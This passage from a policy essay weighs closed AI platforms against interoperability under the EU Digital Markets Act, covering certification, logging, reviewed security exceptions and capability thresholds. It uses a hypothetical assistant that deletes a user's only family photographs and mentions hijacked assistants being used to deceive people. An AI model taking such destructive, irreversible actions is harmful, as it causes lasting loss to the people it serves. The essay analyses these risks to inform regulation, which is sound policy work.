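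A third objection is that the draft gave Google no way to exclude a developer it knew was behaving badly. The final decision lets Google suspend a certified assistant, but this power covers only the restricted features, which don't include Google's on-device models. It may still be unclear how far Google can go in refusing those models to, for example, the maker of an app that undresses people in photographs.

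Finally, one person's consent can expose other people. An assistant that reads the traveller's messages also reads what friends wrote, and a fraudster who controlled the assistant could use those messages to deceive the friends. Apple compares relying on the user's consent to letting a driver decide whether a car needs brakes. Certification could reduce the risk, but the friends still wouldn't have consented.

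Apple's preferred alternative is an intermediary inside the operating system, like its Trusted System Agent. If a rival assistant needed the date of a hotel booking, the intermediary could search the traveller's email and return only the date. It could also hide sensitive screens and ask the traveller to confirm a payment. This would limit the damage from a hijacked assistant whichever model it used. But it would also put Apple's software between every competitor and its users, so Apple could see competitors' requests and handle them slowly or badly. The design would be easier to trust if Siri AI had to use the same intermediary under the same limits.

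### What a closed platform can do better

If one company supplies the model, harness and tools, a victim knows whom to blame. When the hotel room was booked for the wrong month, three suppliers could each blame the other two. Apple similarly argues that opening a phone to other companies spreads responsibility among firms that can't secure the whole system. But a single responsible company helps victims only if the law or a contract makes it pay. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms limit most claims by business customers, even when the same company supplies both the model and the harness. A law can also make the company that deals with the customer liable for the whole loss while leaving the platform open.

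A closed platform also lets its owner see more of how people use it, but the owner sees everything only if those people have no other platform to use. In the attack on Mexican government agencies, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could see both halves of the job. A company that handled all of it might have recognised the attack sooner. Closing both companies' platforms would not have let either one see the whole job, because the attacker could still have opened an account with each.

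The third advantage is speed. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all its users within hours of the government's demand, and Apple disabled Facebook's internal apps by revoking one certificate. An open system can be slower because many operators have to act. Certified access could keep much of this speed, since Google will be able to suspend an assistant's access to sensitive Android features without controlling the assistant's model.

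### What interoperability can do better

Bruegel (2026), a Brussels economic research centre, argues that the EU can use the Digital Markets Act (DMA) to stop the market for AI services from tipping (passing the point where one company is likely to take nearly all of it). Its argument is about competition, but having only one supplier also creates safety problems. A fault or bad decision at that supplier affects everyone, and a government can pressure the supplier to exclude lawful users, as governments have done with app stores.

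Interoperability removes this single veto only if people can use the alternatives in practice. When Fable 5 became unavailable, customers with a working gateway could switch to another provider's model. But the gateway can become the weak point, as the attack on LiteLLM showed, so an open system also needs more than one gateway.

Outsiders can examine separate parts more easily than a sealed product. V³AST-Bench and HarnessRisk could compare models and harnesses only because researchers could recombine them. By contrast, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that the makers of agent products publish little about those products' safety. But a right to connect to a product doesn't include a right to inspect it. The Android decision gives rivals documentation and a chance to test their access, but leaves Gemini's own safety tests private. Wolters Kluwer notes that the final version of the decision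 no longer requires Google to submit public versions of most progress reports unless the Commission asks.

Interoperability also lets people leave an unsafe provider. A company locked in to an unsafe model would have to accept the risk or abandon its agent, but with an open harness it could switch models. However, someone who wants harmful help can also leave a stricter provider, and the leverage condition describes when they will. Customers can't judge a model's safety from how well it does ordinary work, so published safety tests would help careful buyers make better use of the freedom to switch.

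### Four middle courses

Regulators can open a platform and still set conditions. Two cases show what different conditions would achieve. In the first, a traveller asks an assistant to free up space on their phone, and it deletes the only copies of their family photographs. In the second, a fraudster uses an assistant on their own phone to send 500 strangers personalised requests for money.

| Condition | Accident: deleted photographs | Misuse: fraudulent messages |
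|---|---|---|
| Certified access | Can prevent it if the tests include deletion | Limited help, because certification checks the assistant and not its user |
| Access only with logging and verified identity | Doesn't prevent it, but shows what happened and who is responsible | Deters people who use their own names and helps investigators |
| Security exceptions that a regulator reviews | Can let the platform require confirmation before deletion | Can let the platform limit mass messages or suspend the assistant |
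| Stricter rules only for the most capable models | Little help, because weaker models also delete files by mistake | Little help, because weaker models can write the messages |

Certification is best suited to accidents that happen often enough to appear in tests. If an assistant wrongly deletes photographs with probability *p* each time it frees up space, and a certifier runs *n* independent trials, then

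chance that the tests miss the fault = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A test of 200 trials would have about an 82% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 attempts, while a test of 3,000 trials would have about a 5% chance. If a million people then used the assistant for this task once each, it would delete the photographs of about 1,000 of them. A simple restriction, such as keeping deleted files for 30 days, would protect people from faults the tests missed.

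Certification also has to account for model changes. If each new model needed a four-week assessment, every improvement, including safety fixes, would reach users about four weeks late. Without reassessment, the certificate for an assistant that changed models every two months could soon describe a model the assistant no longer used. A regulator could require a short set of safety tests for each new model and a full assessment only when the results changed noticeably.

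A useful log would record the assistant, its model version, the action and any approval, so that the traveller could prove who deleted the photographs. It could also reveal almost everything a person did on their phone. Keeping the log on the phone and releasing only the entries relevant to a dispute would reduce that risk, but a fraudster could erase the log on their own phone. To investigate the fraud, the police would need the messaging service's records and a reliable link between the account and a person.

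Reviewed exceptions would suit dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Google could restrict a feature immediately, but it would have to send its evidence to a regulator and lift the restriction if the regulator rejected its case or missed a deadline. It would also have to apply the restriction to Gemini unless it could show that Gemini didn't pose the same danger. The DMA's integrity exception already requires a justification, but under the Android decision, a suspended rival appeals to a body that Google appoints. An independent body would remove the clearest conflict of interest. It would need technical staff who could judge evidence within days, because a small company might not survive a long suspension even if it eventually won its appeal.

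Rules for only the most capable models would exempt most assistants and small developers. Such rules suit dangers like advanced hacking, which weaker models can't yet do, but are poorly suited to ordinary accidents. In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra was one of the most capable models and also the least careless, so a rule that covered only the leading models would have missed the more careless ones.

The threshold would also be hard to maintain. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so a fixed threshold would soon cover models that anyone could already have downloaded. If a regulator raised the threshold each time open-weight models reached it, the rule would stop covering abilities that had been dangerous enough to restrict a few months earlier.
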